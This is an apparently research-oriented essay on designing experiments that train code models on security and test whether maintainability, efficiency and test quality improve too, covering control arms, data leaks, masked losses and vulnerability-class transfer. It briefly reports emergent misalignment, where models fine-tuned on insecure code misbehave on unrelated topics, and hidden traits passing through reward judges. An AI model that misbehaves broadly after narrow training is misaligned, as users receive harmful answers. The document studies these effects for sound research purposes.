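# Training code models on one quality and testing the others: the design of held-out quality experiments

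## What the experiment asks and how it is built

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers can train such a model further to improve one property of its programs, such as their resistance to attack. In a held-out quality experiment, researchers train a model to improve one property, then measure other properties that they left out of the training. If those also improve, the model may have acquired a general tendency to write good code, but if they don't change, it has probably learned one narrow habit.

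Suppose a team trains a model only to avoid vulnerabilities in Python. Before the training, when a user asked for a function that totals a customer's orders, the model wrote one that pasted the customer's name straight into the database query, which lets an attacker insert commands (an SQL injection). After the training, the function passes the name as a separate parameter, which removes the vulnerability. The experiment measures whether the rest of the function also improved, such as whether its names are clearer, its parts are easier to change, and it fetches all the orders at once, where the old version sent one query per order. If the model also writes tests, the experiment can check whether they cover a customer with no orders. None of these qualities was mentioned in the request or the training.

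A quality dimension is a measurable property of code. In this example, security is the trained dimension. Maintainability, execution efficiency and the thoroughness of the tests the model writes are held-out dimensions, which are left out of the training data, the prompts and the grader (the program or model that scores outputs during training).

Companies consistently rank maintainability first among the qualities of generated code, according to *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), but a team can check security more directly, by attacking the program. If training on a quality that is easy to check also improved those that are hard to check, developers could improve the harder ones with little extra work. Otherwise, they would need to train for each quality separately.

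### Three ways to train a code model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a request and a good answer. It adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. Formally, it minimizes the sum of −log p(token | request and preceding tokens) over all tokens in the answers.

Preference training needs two answers to the same request, one better than the other. In the common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) studied DPO on six preferences: correctness, security, efficiency, low complexity, conciseness and freedom from "code smells", which are signs of deeper design problems. The paper justifies the last three in similar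 terms, as aids to readability or maintenance, so they may not be distinct qualities.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for a request without being given any answers. A grader gives each program a numerical reward, and training makes programs with higher rewards more likely. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trained a model with a reward based partly on whether the code was free of vulnerabilities. Without that part of the reward, the share of safe programs dropped sharply and functionality recovered.

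The methods differ in how much information they give the model. Code written to be secure also has names, a structure and a running time, and a model trained on it as an example learns from all of them. A reward gives the model only one number per program, although a badly chosen grader can still mix several qualities into that number. Researchers often combine the methods. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and results got worse when either stage was missing. Combining them is sensible engineering, but in a held-out experiment it leaves two possible causes for any change in maintainability.

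For anything to transfer, the method must first change the trained dimension, which it usually does. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced security weaknesses more consistently than prompting did, across models and programming languages. But the effect can be small. The same paper cites an earlier study in which fine-tuning on vulnerability fixes improved secure code generation by only about 6.4% in C and 5.4% in C++. An experiment that starts from so small an effect could easily miss any transfer to other qualities.

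### The qualities, and why correctness stands apart

The usual reference for naming qualities is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023). It divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Performance efficiency means that a product works within set time and throughput limits and uses resources efficiently. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a web page summarizing the standard, defines security as giving people and other programs only the data access that suits their authorization, and maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product.

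Some of the nine characteristics make sense only for a whole system. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* puts safety and compatibility in that group, and treats maintainability and security as assessable from the code. Test thoroughness is not one of the nine, so an experimenter has to define it separately, for example as the share of planted bugs that the model's tests catch.

Functional correctness, which falls under functional suitability in ISO's model, is a precondition in this experiment. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, treats it as a control variable and not as a target, because a technique that improves some other quality by breaking the program has not made the code better. This matters most for security, since a program that does nothing is trivially secure. The team therefore measures correctness in every version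 of the training and scores the other dimensions both on all programs and on the working ones alone, but does not count a rise in correctness as a success of the experiment.

All these dimensions apply to the same lines of code. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a short web page handler for registering users. It puts raw input into an SQL query, calls a function that newer versions of the pandas data library no longer include, and does not handle errors in its database operations. A model that has learned to repair the query will not fix the other two faults unless what it learned also applies beyond queries.

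### Five explanations for one improvement

If the trained model's functions turn out to be easier to maintain, there are at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

The experiment is interesting because training a model to write secure code might strengthen a general disposition towards good code. If it does, maintainability, efficiency and tests should improve together, both on tasks where security plays no part, such as sorting a list or parsing a date, and on requests that look nothing like the training prompts.

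Research outside code quality gives this some support. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits and saw health and mental-health evaluations improve, even though the training included no health-related data. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work in which a broad change like this was easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. But these results concern conduct, and whether readability and security in code are linked in the same way has to be tested separately. A caveat in the paper on beneficial traits also applies directly to code quality experiments. Evaluations that look very different can depend on one underlying tendency, honesty in that case, which makes it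 hard to tell how far the model has generalized.

A narrow skill can produce the improvement without any such disposition. Kadam notes that secure and insecure programs often differ in a few tokens, such as a call that cleans the input or a parameterized query. A model could learn little beyond those tokens and still score higher on maintainability wherever it writes a parameterized query, because such a query is also easier to read than one built by joining strings. If this account is right, scores should rise on tasks with databases or user input but not on the date parser. Some scores could also fall, because input checks take time to run and make functions longer. *EffiPair* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up generated code, acknowledges a similar trade-off in that faster versions may be more compact or specialized, and harder to understand or modify.

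The improvement may also come from a leak in the team's own materials. A leak is any route by which information about a held-out dimension enters the training. For example, the secure examples may come from senior developers who also choose good names. Or the grader may be a static analyzer, a tool that reports likely defects by reading code without running it, with rules that cover style as well as security. In either case, maintainability was not really held out. If so, the improvement should match what leaked, such as better names but no faster loops, and should disappear once the team cleans the data or switches off the rules.

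A gain in maintainability could also come from drift, the change that fine-tuning causes regardless of which quality the team trains. Drift can be large. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on data that contained no code, and both models then wrote more vulnerable programs while functional correctness stayed level or improved. Even benign text raised vulnerabilities, though by less than half the 34% relative increase from hazardous text. Drift can also be mistaken for a finding. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that began with better alignment lost more of it after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but the paper acknowledges that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. If drift explains the gain in maintainability, a similar gain should appear after an equal amount of training on something else.

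The fifth possibility is a pattern that depends on context. If every training prompt described a web application in the same template, the model may have tied careful code to that template. Held-out dimensions, perhaps all of them, would then improve on prompts of that form and return to their old level on a plain request. A narrow skill such as parameterizing queries would instead show up wherever the program contains a query, however the user phrased the request. The wording of the test prompts therefore matters too. Kadam observes that benchmarks that state the quality requirement in the prompt measure how well a model follows instructions, not the quality of the code it writes by default.

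### The arms of the design

The team trains several versions of the model to tell these explanations apart. Each version, called an arm, should differ from the arm it is compared with in one stated respect. The starting model, the settings and the dose (the amount of training) stay the same. In the table, "measured" means the team scores the dimension after training, but the arm's training does not target it.

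| Arm | Training | Security | Correctness | Maintainability | Efficiency | Model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Trained arm | Secure examples, or a security reward that only working programs can earn | Trained | Required | Held out | Held out | Held out |
| Random-reward arm | Reinforcement learning with a reward that carries no information about the code | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured | Measured |
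| Correctness-only arm | Reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests | Measured | Trained | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Matched-data arm | Examples equal in prompts, length and style, without the trained quality | Measured | Required | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| All-dimensions arm | Examples or rewards for every quality | Trained | Required | Trained | Trained | Trained |

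Comparing the trained arm with the untouched model gives only the raw change. The other arms show how much of that change has to do with security.

If the team trains on examples, the matched-data arm is the main control for the effects of fine-tuning itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a different purpose. For each of four model families, it compared the original model with one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on matched secure code, using the same training recipe for both fine-tunes. If the team trains with rewards, the random-reward arm shows how reinforcement learning itself changes the model when the reward carries no useful information.

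The experiment includes a correctness-only arm because a sensible security reward also requires working code, and practice at writing working code might improve maintainability by itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses such an arm as a standard control in its study of rewards for speed. Tests written for optimization may still be used to check correctness, but timing does not affect the reward. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline with a correctness-only reward, against 15.0% with a reward that included performance. Rewarding correctness alone therefore missed many possible speed gains, at least in that set-up, which used one seed for every run.

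The all-dimensions arm is a positive control. If maintainability does not change in the trained arm, the training may not have transferred, the model may be unable to improve at this dose, or the instrument may be too coarse to detect an improvement. The last two explanations become much less likely if maintainability rises in the all-dimensions arm, where the team trains it directly.

Transfer is the change in a held-out dimension caused by training on another dimension, beyond what the control arms show. Suppose the untouched model's code has 20 maintainability problems per thousand lines, the trained arm's has 15 and the matched-data arm's has 17. The trained arm improved by 5, but the matched-data arm improved by 3 without any security in its data, so the estimated transfer is 2. If the all-dimensions arm comes down to 8, the measure could have detected a far larger effect than the team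 found.

The control arms are good at removing drift, but even the full set can miss a leak. The secure examples may be better written than their matched counterparts in ways that nobody noticed, and only an inspection of the data, prompts and graders will find this. To separate a disposition from a narrow skill or a context-bound pattern, the team also has to vary the test tasks, including some with no security content and some in a form unlike the training prompts. The conclusion that the model has acquired a disposition rests partly on eliminating the other explanations, so its strength depends on how thoroughly the team has ruled them out.

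### Why the question is open

Most researchers who train code models for quality have not measured the qualities they did not target. Kadam's review, which runs to October 2026, covers 628 studies. Of the 124 in its training category, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any quality they did not target. Across all 628 studies, including those on prompting and feedback methods, 70 (11%) did so. Kadam concludes that the effects of most techniques on other qualities are unknown, which does not mean they are neutral.

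The review is a single-author preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted the data from the full texts, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second coder, working independently on a sample, agreed with 85.6% of the extracted fields. If 14.4% of the entries behind the training count were wrong, the true number could be closer to 30 than 15, but about three in four training studies would still have measured nothing beyond their target and perhaps correctness. Kadam also could not retrieve 687 of the 1,777 reports sought. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the overall picture would hold even with a fair number of mistakes.

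The count of 15 is generous in that it includes any study that measures at least one untargeted quality, even without a check for leaks or a control arm. The review also excluded work that targets tests instead of program code, so it provides little information for the last column of the table. Its own re-evaluation of techniques scores fine-tuned models on several dimensions, but it compares them with samples from the model without fine-tuning rather than with random-reward or matched-data controls. He et al., who reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, describe a similar gap, with few studies isolating one property of a dataset while holding the model and the conditions of its use constant.

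The parts of the design exist separately, in the correctness-only rewards and matched fine-tunes described above. Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study of a code model that combines one trained quality, several held-out qualities, a check for leaks, and control arms for both drift and correctness. Such a study may exist outside preprints. Until one appears, nobody can say with much confidence whether a model that learns to write safer Python also learns to write better Python.

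## Choosing which quality to train and which to withhold

How much the team can learn depends on which quality it trains and which it withholds, because some qualities rise and fall together regardless of what the model has learned, and others can barely change.

### What makes a pair informative

The trained and withheld qualities must be able to vary independently. To check this, the team can try to write one function in four versions: secure and maintainable, secure and hard to maintain, insecure and maintainable, and insecure and hard to maintain. All four are easy to write for a database lookup, so security and maintainability pass. Conciseness and low complexity are harder to separate, since a shorter function usually has fewer branches.

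The qualities also need different measuring tools. If one static analyzer counts both vulnerabilities and maintainability problems, a model that learns to avoid its warnings will score better on both. Kadam compared many techniques with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several programs and a ranker keeps the best one. Fine-tuning and a loop that feeds analyzer warnings back to the model clearly beat this baseline only on issue counts from their own analyzers. A language model judge gave the feedback loop's code lower ratings for every model.

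The base model's score on the held-out quality must also leave room for both gains and losses. If, for example, the untrained model's tests already catch 97% of planted bugs, training can raise that by at most three points. Kadam's results on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, may show such a ceiling. On the two models with the best initial scores, almost every technique lowered correctness, in one case by 9.94 points. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness beyond the margin of error. HumanEval+ has probably also leaked into training data, so a ceiling may not fully explain the results. A short pilot with the base model lets the team replace tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never does well.

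### Mechanical overlap

Even with separate instruments, a security fix changes the code that the other instruments measure. Mechanical overlap is the change in a held-out score that the fix alone causes when the model writes everything else as before. The function below reads an invoice from a folder. In the first version, a user can supply a name such as `../passwords` and reach a file outside the folder, a weakness called path traversal.

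```python
def read_invoice(name):
    return (INVOICES / name).read_text()
```

```python
def read_invoice(name):
    path = (INVOICES / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(INVOICES):
        raise ValueError("invalid invoice name")
    return path.read_text()
```

The fix adds three lines and a branch, so cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) rises from 1 to 2. A maintainability score based on complexity gets worse, although most reviewers would prefer the fixed version.

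The number of branches that security training adds to a program depends on which fix the model uses. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) introduced SVEN, a method that trains a short numerical prefix to steer a code model towards secure programs without changing the model's weights. With the prefix, the model almost always avoided path traversal by calling `safe_join`, a library function that does the check internally and adds no branch to the program. But in a C program that copies user input into memory, the model added two checks for failed operations, each with its own branch.

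The parameterized query from the earlier example improves both qualities without adding a line or a branch:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

```python
cur.execute("SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

Other fixes don't affect readability but make the program slower. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that lengthens an encryption key from 1024 to 2048 bits. Only one number changes, but the longer key takes longer to generate. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026), a study of cryptographic mistakes, includes a pair of programs in which the fix raises the number of key-derivation rounds from 100 to 100,000. The extra work is meant to slow down an attacker who is guessing passwords, but an efficiency benchmark would still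 count it as a loss.

When qualities overlap, improving one can therefore help or harm the other. *Fixing Vulnerabilities Potentially Hinders Maintainability* (2021) argues that security fixes can make software harder to maintain. This is plausible for added checks but much less so for parameterized queries.

Program length affects several scores at once. *MoTCoder* (2023), which trains models to write modular code, measures maintainability with a common index:

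MI = max(0, 171 − 5.2 log₂ V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 log₂ LOC + 50 sin √(2.46 C))

V is a measure of program size based on its operators and operands, CC is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is the number of lines, and C is the share of lines that are comments. With this formula, halving both the lines and V adds 21.4 points to the index, while removing a branch adds only 0.23. A shorter program also has fewer places for a vulnerability or a style warning. If security training happens to make programs shorter, vulnerability counts, warning counts and the index can all improve even if the code is otherwise no better.

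Scores per thousand lines have the opposite weakness. A 100-line program with two maintainability problems scores 20 per thousand lines. If the model adds ten clean lines of input checks, the score falls to 18.2, although both problems are still there. The team should therefore report raw counts, rates and program length together.

### Scoring a pair before training

The team can estimate the overlap before it trains anything. It needs pairs of programs that differ only in a security fix, drawn from the kinds of vulnerability it plans to train on. It runs each held-out instrument on both programs and averages the difference, d. If training is expected to raise the share of programs containing such a fix by Δp, the expected mechanical change is

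M = Δp × d

Suppose the fixes add 1.2 branches on average and the team hopes to raise the share of secure programs from 60% to 85% (all numbers here are invented). Then M is 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.3 extra branches per program. If complexity rises by about 0.3 after training, the fixes alone can explain the increase. If complexity stays level, the model may have simplified something else. To compare instruments with different units, the team can divide M by the standard deviation of the score across the base model's programs. If the standard deviation is 3 branches, the overlap score is 0.1. The pair is a poor choice if M is as large as the smallest transfer the team hopes to detect, unless the team can test the held-out quality on tasks where no security fix applies.

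The team should calculate d separately for each kind of vulnerability. Path checks add branches and better queries may remove warnings, so an overall average near zero could come from two large effects that cancel out. The estimate also assumes that the trained model's fixes resemble those in the pairs, but they may not, as `safe_join` shows. After training, the team can repeat the calculation with the actual change in Δp and a sample of the model's own fixes.

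On tasks with no security content, such as the date parser, Δp is zero, so any change in maintainability needs another explanation.

### A ladder of distance

Held-out tests can be similar to the training or very different from it. A team that tests only the most different case learns little from a failure, because it can't tell how far the training's effect extended. It's better to test several degrees of similarity.

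| What the training leaves out | Example test for the security-trained model |
|---|---|
| The task | SQL injection in a hotel booking system, after training on online shops |
| The vulnerability class | Path traversal, after training only on SQL injection |
| The programming language | SQL injection in Java, after training only in Python |
| The quality | Clear names and structure in a date parser |
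| Code altogether | An honest answer to a question about medicine |

The pattern across the ladder helps to interpret each result. Suppose the model learns to avoid SQL injection but not path traversal, yet its date parsers become easier to maintain. A leak or drift would be a more likely explanation than a general concern for good code, which we would expect to reduce path traversal too. This inference can be wrong, because emergent misalignment shows that training can have broad effects without having nearer ones.

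Most of the evidence concerns withheld vulnerability classes. Researchers usually identify these classes by number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. SVEN's training data covered nine classes. SafeCoder, the method in He and Vero's paper, added 1,268 security examples covering 25 classes to ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Both methods focus training on the tokens that make a program secure or insecure. The table gives the percentage of secure programs before and after security training.

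| Method and model | Trained classes | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B, 4 withheld classes | 59.1 → 92.3 | 53.4 → 77.1 |
| SVEN, CodeGen-2.7B, 13 other withheld classes | 59.1 → 92.3 | 49.1 → 57.3 |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 62.9 → 92.1 | 61.4 → 57.4 |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 → 91.2 | 49.3 → 50.4 |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9 → 90.9 | 63.3 → 62.8 |
| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 63.1 → 89.6 | 57.7 → 67.4 |

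SVEN's gain of 23.7 points on four withheld classes was uneven, which weakens it as evidence of transfer. A few test scenarios improved a lot, while one on file permissions got worse by 19.9%. One of the scenarios that improved belongs to CWE-119, a broad class of memory errors that includes out-of-bounds reads and writes. SVEN trained on both of those, so CWE-119 was not really a new class. On the 13 other classes the gain was only 8.2 points.

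SafeCoder's gain averaged 1.6 points on withheld vulnerability classes and about 25 points on the classes used in training. Only Mistral-7B improved much on the withheld classes. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* concludes that the method does not generalize strongly across vulnerability classes.

SafeCoder also made a stricter comparison than SVEN, because its baseline was the same models after ordinary instruction tuning. That tuning had raised StarCoder-1B's security on the trained classes from 55.6% to 62.9%, and a comparison with the untouched model would have attributed those 7.3 points to the security examples. SVEN compared with the untouched model, but its training involved no instruction tuning. The two papers also withheld different classes, and because SafeCoder trained on 25, those left over may have been less similar to the trained ones.

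These results suggest that security training transfers weakly between vulnerability classes unless the classes are closely related. All of the models are small and old by 2026 standards, so a current model might do better. The later *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports strong generalization for CodeLlama-7B, with 69.2% of programs secure on a benchmark of 44 classes. But that benchmark includes classes from the training data, so measuring transfer would require a separate score for the withheld classes.

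### What cryptographic fixes have in common

Lu and colleagues looked for shared structure inside the models. They built 48,000 pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, covering ten kinds of cryptographic mistake in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. For each pair, they recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a program, and subtracted those for the insecure version from those for the secure one. The difference is a "repair vector", a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to the fix.

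The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Fixes for the same mistake in different languages had average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model, while fixes for different mistakes in the same language averaged only 0.10 to 0.13. For these programs, changing the language altered the direction much less than changing the kind of mistake. A team working on cryptography should probably put a withheld language before a withheld vulnerability class on its ladder, but the order may differ in other domains.

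The study also used probes, simple classifiers that label programs as secure or insecure from the model's activations. The researchers trained each probe without one of the ten mistakes or without one of the four languages, then tested it on programs from the omitted group. They used the test scores to choose which layer of the model to work on.

They then extracted one direction shared by many fixes and added it to the model's activations while it wrote new programs. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of secure programs by 9.7 percentage points. The gain was 9.2 points when they calculated the direction without the tested language, 8.4 without the tested kind of mistake, and 8.5 without both. The share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid also rose, but by less.

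That is much better retention than SafeCoder achieved, for several possible reasons. The model's weights never changed, and the researchers looked for a direction that many fixes had in common, whereas fine-tuning can improve the trained classes without using anything shared. They also chose the layer and strength of the intervention using the full dataset, including the groups they later left out. Finally, some of the ten mistakes are nearly the same. Predictable keys, predictable starting values for encryption and predictable salts (values mixed into a password before hashing) are all fixed by replacing a constant with a random value, so leaving out one of them still leaves two very similar mistakes in the set.

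The study makes transfer between vulnerability classes more plausible, since the models already represent something common to different fixes. It does not establish whether ordinary security training would strengthen that shared representation.

### When better models are better at everything

Testing another quality instead of another vulnerability introduces a new confound, general capability. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security improved with general capability, while efficiency did not. If the team's training makes the model a slightly better programmer overall, for example because a stronger model wrote the secure examples, maintainability may improve too. That improvement would look the same as one caused by a new general tendency to write good code.

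Efficiency is a useful quality to hold out because a general gain in capability is less likely to raise it, so an improvement after security training would be harder to attribute to such a gain. Kadam cites similar evidence from EvalPerf, a benchmark that runs programs on demanding inputs, where scaling up models did not reliably make their code more efficient.

Efficiency may be hard to change, though, or the measurements may be too noisy to show a change. In about half the cases in Kadam's direct comparison, efficiency techniques shortened the running time without reducing the number of instructions the processor executed, so a team that measured only time would have reached a different conclusion from one that counted only instructions. If efficiency does not change in the trained arm, a change in the all-dimensions arm is needed to show that it could have. The team should also choose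 efficiency tasks without security content, because some security fixes are meant to slow programs down. It makes sense to withhold maintainability as well, because it may be more likely to change, although it is more exposed to the confound.

A correlation between two qualities across models is weak evidence that training a model on one will improve the other. The thirteen models differ in size, data and training methods. A developer that pays for secure training examples probably pays for readable ones too, so security and maintainability would rise together across models even if neither affected the other. Training a single model on security avoids this problem because only the security examples change. Nor does a missing correlation rule out transfer, since efficiency could be unrelated to capability across models and still improve when a particular model learns to write secure code.

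The link with capability is also weaker than the overall trend suggests. *PreMaQ* (2026), which tries to predict the maintainability of generated code before a model writes it, compared four models. Correctness increased with model size, but neither predicted which model wrote the most maintainable code. On most tasks, several models could produce working solutions, which differed substantially in quality. So the team cannot simply predict maintainability from correctness and subtract the prediction.

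### Predicting how far the training will reach

Distance on the ladder has so far been a matter of judgement, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a way to measure it in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned models on harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They used the original model's activations to calculate the average position of each dataset's training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that point. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the test prompts that were closer to it. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

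This is good evidence that representations can predict where the effects of training will appear, but the correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well they predict a single answer. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out noise, and they reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which could make harmful answers more likely. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem, which is reassuring for work on code.

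Data format also mattered. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A held-out test whose format differs from the training prompts may therefore show less transfer for that reason alone. The team should vary format separately from the quality it is testing.

The team could use the same calculation before training to rank its held-out tasks by distance from the security prompts. If maintainability improves less on more distant tasks, the improvement probably depends on what those prompts contain. If it improves about equally on all tasks, the cause could be either a general disposition or drift.

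The method can't rank the held-out qualities. It measures the distance between prompts, and a request for a date parser is equally far from the training data whether the team scores the answer for maintainability or for speed. The repair vectors from the cryptography study might make a ranking possible. The team could write pairs of programs that differ only in readability, and others that differ only in speed, then check which set's repair vector lies closer to the one for security fixes. Neither study tested whether this comparison predicts transfer between qualities, so the team should record the result as a prediction before training and check it afterwards.

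## Training by examples and keeping the data and prompts clean

A team that trains a model on examples needs programs that are secure but otherwise ordinary, because the model can learn any other quality that sets them apart. How easily this happens depends on where the examples come from and which of their tokens the team trains on.

### Making pairs of programs

Datasets for secure coding often contain pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a vulnerability and one without, together with a request that fits both. The pairs can come from the history of real projects. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* collected pairs for SafeCoder by searching more than 145 million GitHub commits (recorded changes) for messages with security keywords. It dropped commits that edited more than 40 lines or more than two files, because large commits usually add features or reorganize code.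 The static analyzer CodeQL then confirmed 1,211 vulnerability fixes, and 465 pairs remained after balancing and cleaning. GPT-4 wrote the request for each pair, with instructions to describe what both versions do and leave out anything specific to security.

The size limit also helps a held-out experiment, but it doesn't guarantee clean pairs. A programmer who repairs a query may well rename a variable at the same time, and both edits fit easily into 40 lines.

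A stronger model can also write the pairs. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, prompted GPT-4o with descriptions of 534 security issues and the names of 75 Python libraries, and obtained almost 10,000 pairs. At first, 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs still had security issues. Feeding warnings from static analyzers back to GPT-4o lowered this to 12.7% after one round and 9.4% after three. But the extra rounds produced over-engineered code, and a model trained on it solved fewer general programming problems (36.5%, against 38.9% for a model trained on the code from one round). In a held-out experiment, needless complexity in the secure examples would leak into the model's code and make its other qualities worse, and the team might mistake this for a side effect of learning security.

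### Training on every token or only on the fix

The fine-tuning loss described earlier covers every token of the secure program. For a request i and a program o, it is

L_full = −Σₜ log P(oₜ | i, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

A masked loss multiplies each term by mₜ, which is 1 if the token differs from the insecure version and 0 if both versions share it:

L_masked = −Σₜ mₜ log P(oₜ | i, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

SafeCoder combines this with a loss that makes the insecure version's own tokens less likely. If v is the insecure program and nₜ marks the tokens that differ from the secure one, that loss is

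L_insecure = −Σₜ nₜ log(1 − P(vₜ | i, v₁ … vₜ₋₁))

In an invented example, a program has 100 tokens and the fix changes 8 of them. With the full loss, the other 92 terms train the model on names, structure and comments unrelated to the fix. Masking sets those terms to zero. This narrows what can leak, because a good variable name elsewhere in the program no longer affects the loss.

However, the mask marks every difference in the text, whatever its purpose. If the programmer also renamed a variable, and the new name accounts for 4 of the 8 changed tokens, renaming makes up 4% of the terms in the full loss but half of those in the masked loss. Masking leaves good habits that both versions share out of the loss, but it gives more weight to any that appear only in the secure version.

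So with a masked loss, the team needs to know how the secure program differs from the insecure one. With the full loss, it also needs to know how the secure program differs from what the model would have written on its own, because even if both programs in a pair are equally well written, the model can learn better naming from them if its own names were worse than theirs.

Masking also made SafeCoder's security training more effective. Without masks, the share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2, while correctness hardly changed. The paper did not measure maintainability, so the argument that masking protects against leaks is based only on the formula.

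The mask may also make training too narrow. A model trained only on a placeholder and a parameter could learn to write parameterized queries without improving at anything more general. A team that has the resources should train one version with the mask and one without. If maintainability improves only in the unmasked version, the team should first suspect a leak through the unchanged tokens, although the richer training signal could also be responsible.

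Masks on the security data don't apply to the other training data. SafeCoder adds 5 or 12 times as much ordinary instruction data, depending on the model, and trains on it with the full loss. For the coding models, this data consisted of 33,000 general coding examples. A team that uses this method also has to check the ordinary data and give the same data to its control arm.

### Preference pairs

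Preference training uses both programs at once. Saqib and colleagues started from SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, and added masks. For a secure program s and an insecure program v, with lengths |s| and |v|, their method calculates

Δ = (β/|s|) Σₜ mₜ log P(sₜ) − (β/|v|) Σₜ nₜ log P(vₜ)

and minimizes

L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σₜ (1 − mₜ) log P(sₜ)

where each probability depends on the request and the preceding tokens. Δ rises as the changed tokens in the secure program become more likely relative to those in the insecure one. The constant β sets the scale, γ is the margin by which the secure version should win, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the unchanged tokens, with a small weight α (0.05 in the experiments).

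On one security benchmark, 11.4% of StarCoder2-7B's programs were insecure after training with the complete method. Without the masks, 32.0% were insecure, no better than after fine-tuning alone (31.6%). Without the last term, only 8.0% were insecure, but the model solved 27.4% of general programming problems instead of 38.9%, which is a good practical reason to keep the term. In a held-out experiment, however, the last term puts every unchanged token back into the training, so the team has to check the secure programs as thoroughly as it would for the full loss.

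The model also learned to explain the vulnerability and its fix before writing the code. Without these explanations, security barely changed, with 12.2% of programs insecure, but the share of problems solved fell to 18.8%. Saqib and colleagues think the explanations stop the model from concentrating too much on security. Since text about security had a large effect on how many problems the model solved, a team can't assume that explanations affect only the quality they describe. The researchers also noticed that preference training sometimes led models to add exception handling and wrapper functions, which would probably change a maintainability score even if the data contained no leak.

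### How a held-out quality gets in

The most obvious leak is text that names a held-out quality. A comment such as "parameterized, so it is safer and easier to read" teaches the model that security and readability go together. Requests for "clean" or "production-ready" code can also leak, because whoever writes the answers will probably take more care over structure and names, and the model will learn from those answers.

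The same applies to the instructions for a teacher, a model that writes training examples for another model, the student. *Secure-Instruct* asked its teachers for an "easily understandable" secure program for each class of vulnerability. The student never sees this phrase, but it trains on programs written to satisfy it. That was sensible for a project meant to produce good training data, but it would spoil an experiment that holds out maintainability. Part of the dataset pairs secure programs with vulnerable ones, and the request for the vulnerable program contained the same phrase, so both versions are probably readable. The larger part has 15,600 secure programs without insecure counterparts, and the researchers trained on these with the full loss.

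A dataset can also display a quality that no text mentions. A strong teacher may add type annotations, short functions and error handling to everything it writes. If the same teacher writes the control data, these habits appear in both arms and cancel out. But when asked for secure code, the teacher may also write more careful code in other respects. The student would then be copying the teacher's link between qualities rather than forming its own.

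Finally, the training data may overlap with the evaluation. If the training data contains a date parser much like the one in the maintainability test, the student can reproduce a readable solution from memory. Removing examples by label is not enough to prevent this. Saqib and colleagues removed every vulnerability class that appeared in two of their security benchmarks and trained StarCoder2-7B on the rest. On one of the benchmarks, 16.6% of the trained model's programs were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on all classes and 56.3% for the original model.

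The remaining data probably included near relatives of the removed classes, since the complete dataset covers 431 vulnerability classes, many of them closely related. This weakens the evidence that transfer to new classes was much stronger than with SafeCoder. The comparison with the untouched model also doesn't account for drift.

Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge model's hidden traits can also reach another model through rewards, even when the judge provides only scores.

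### An audit before training

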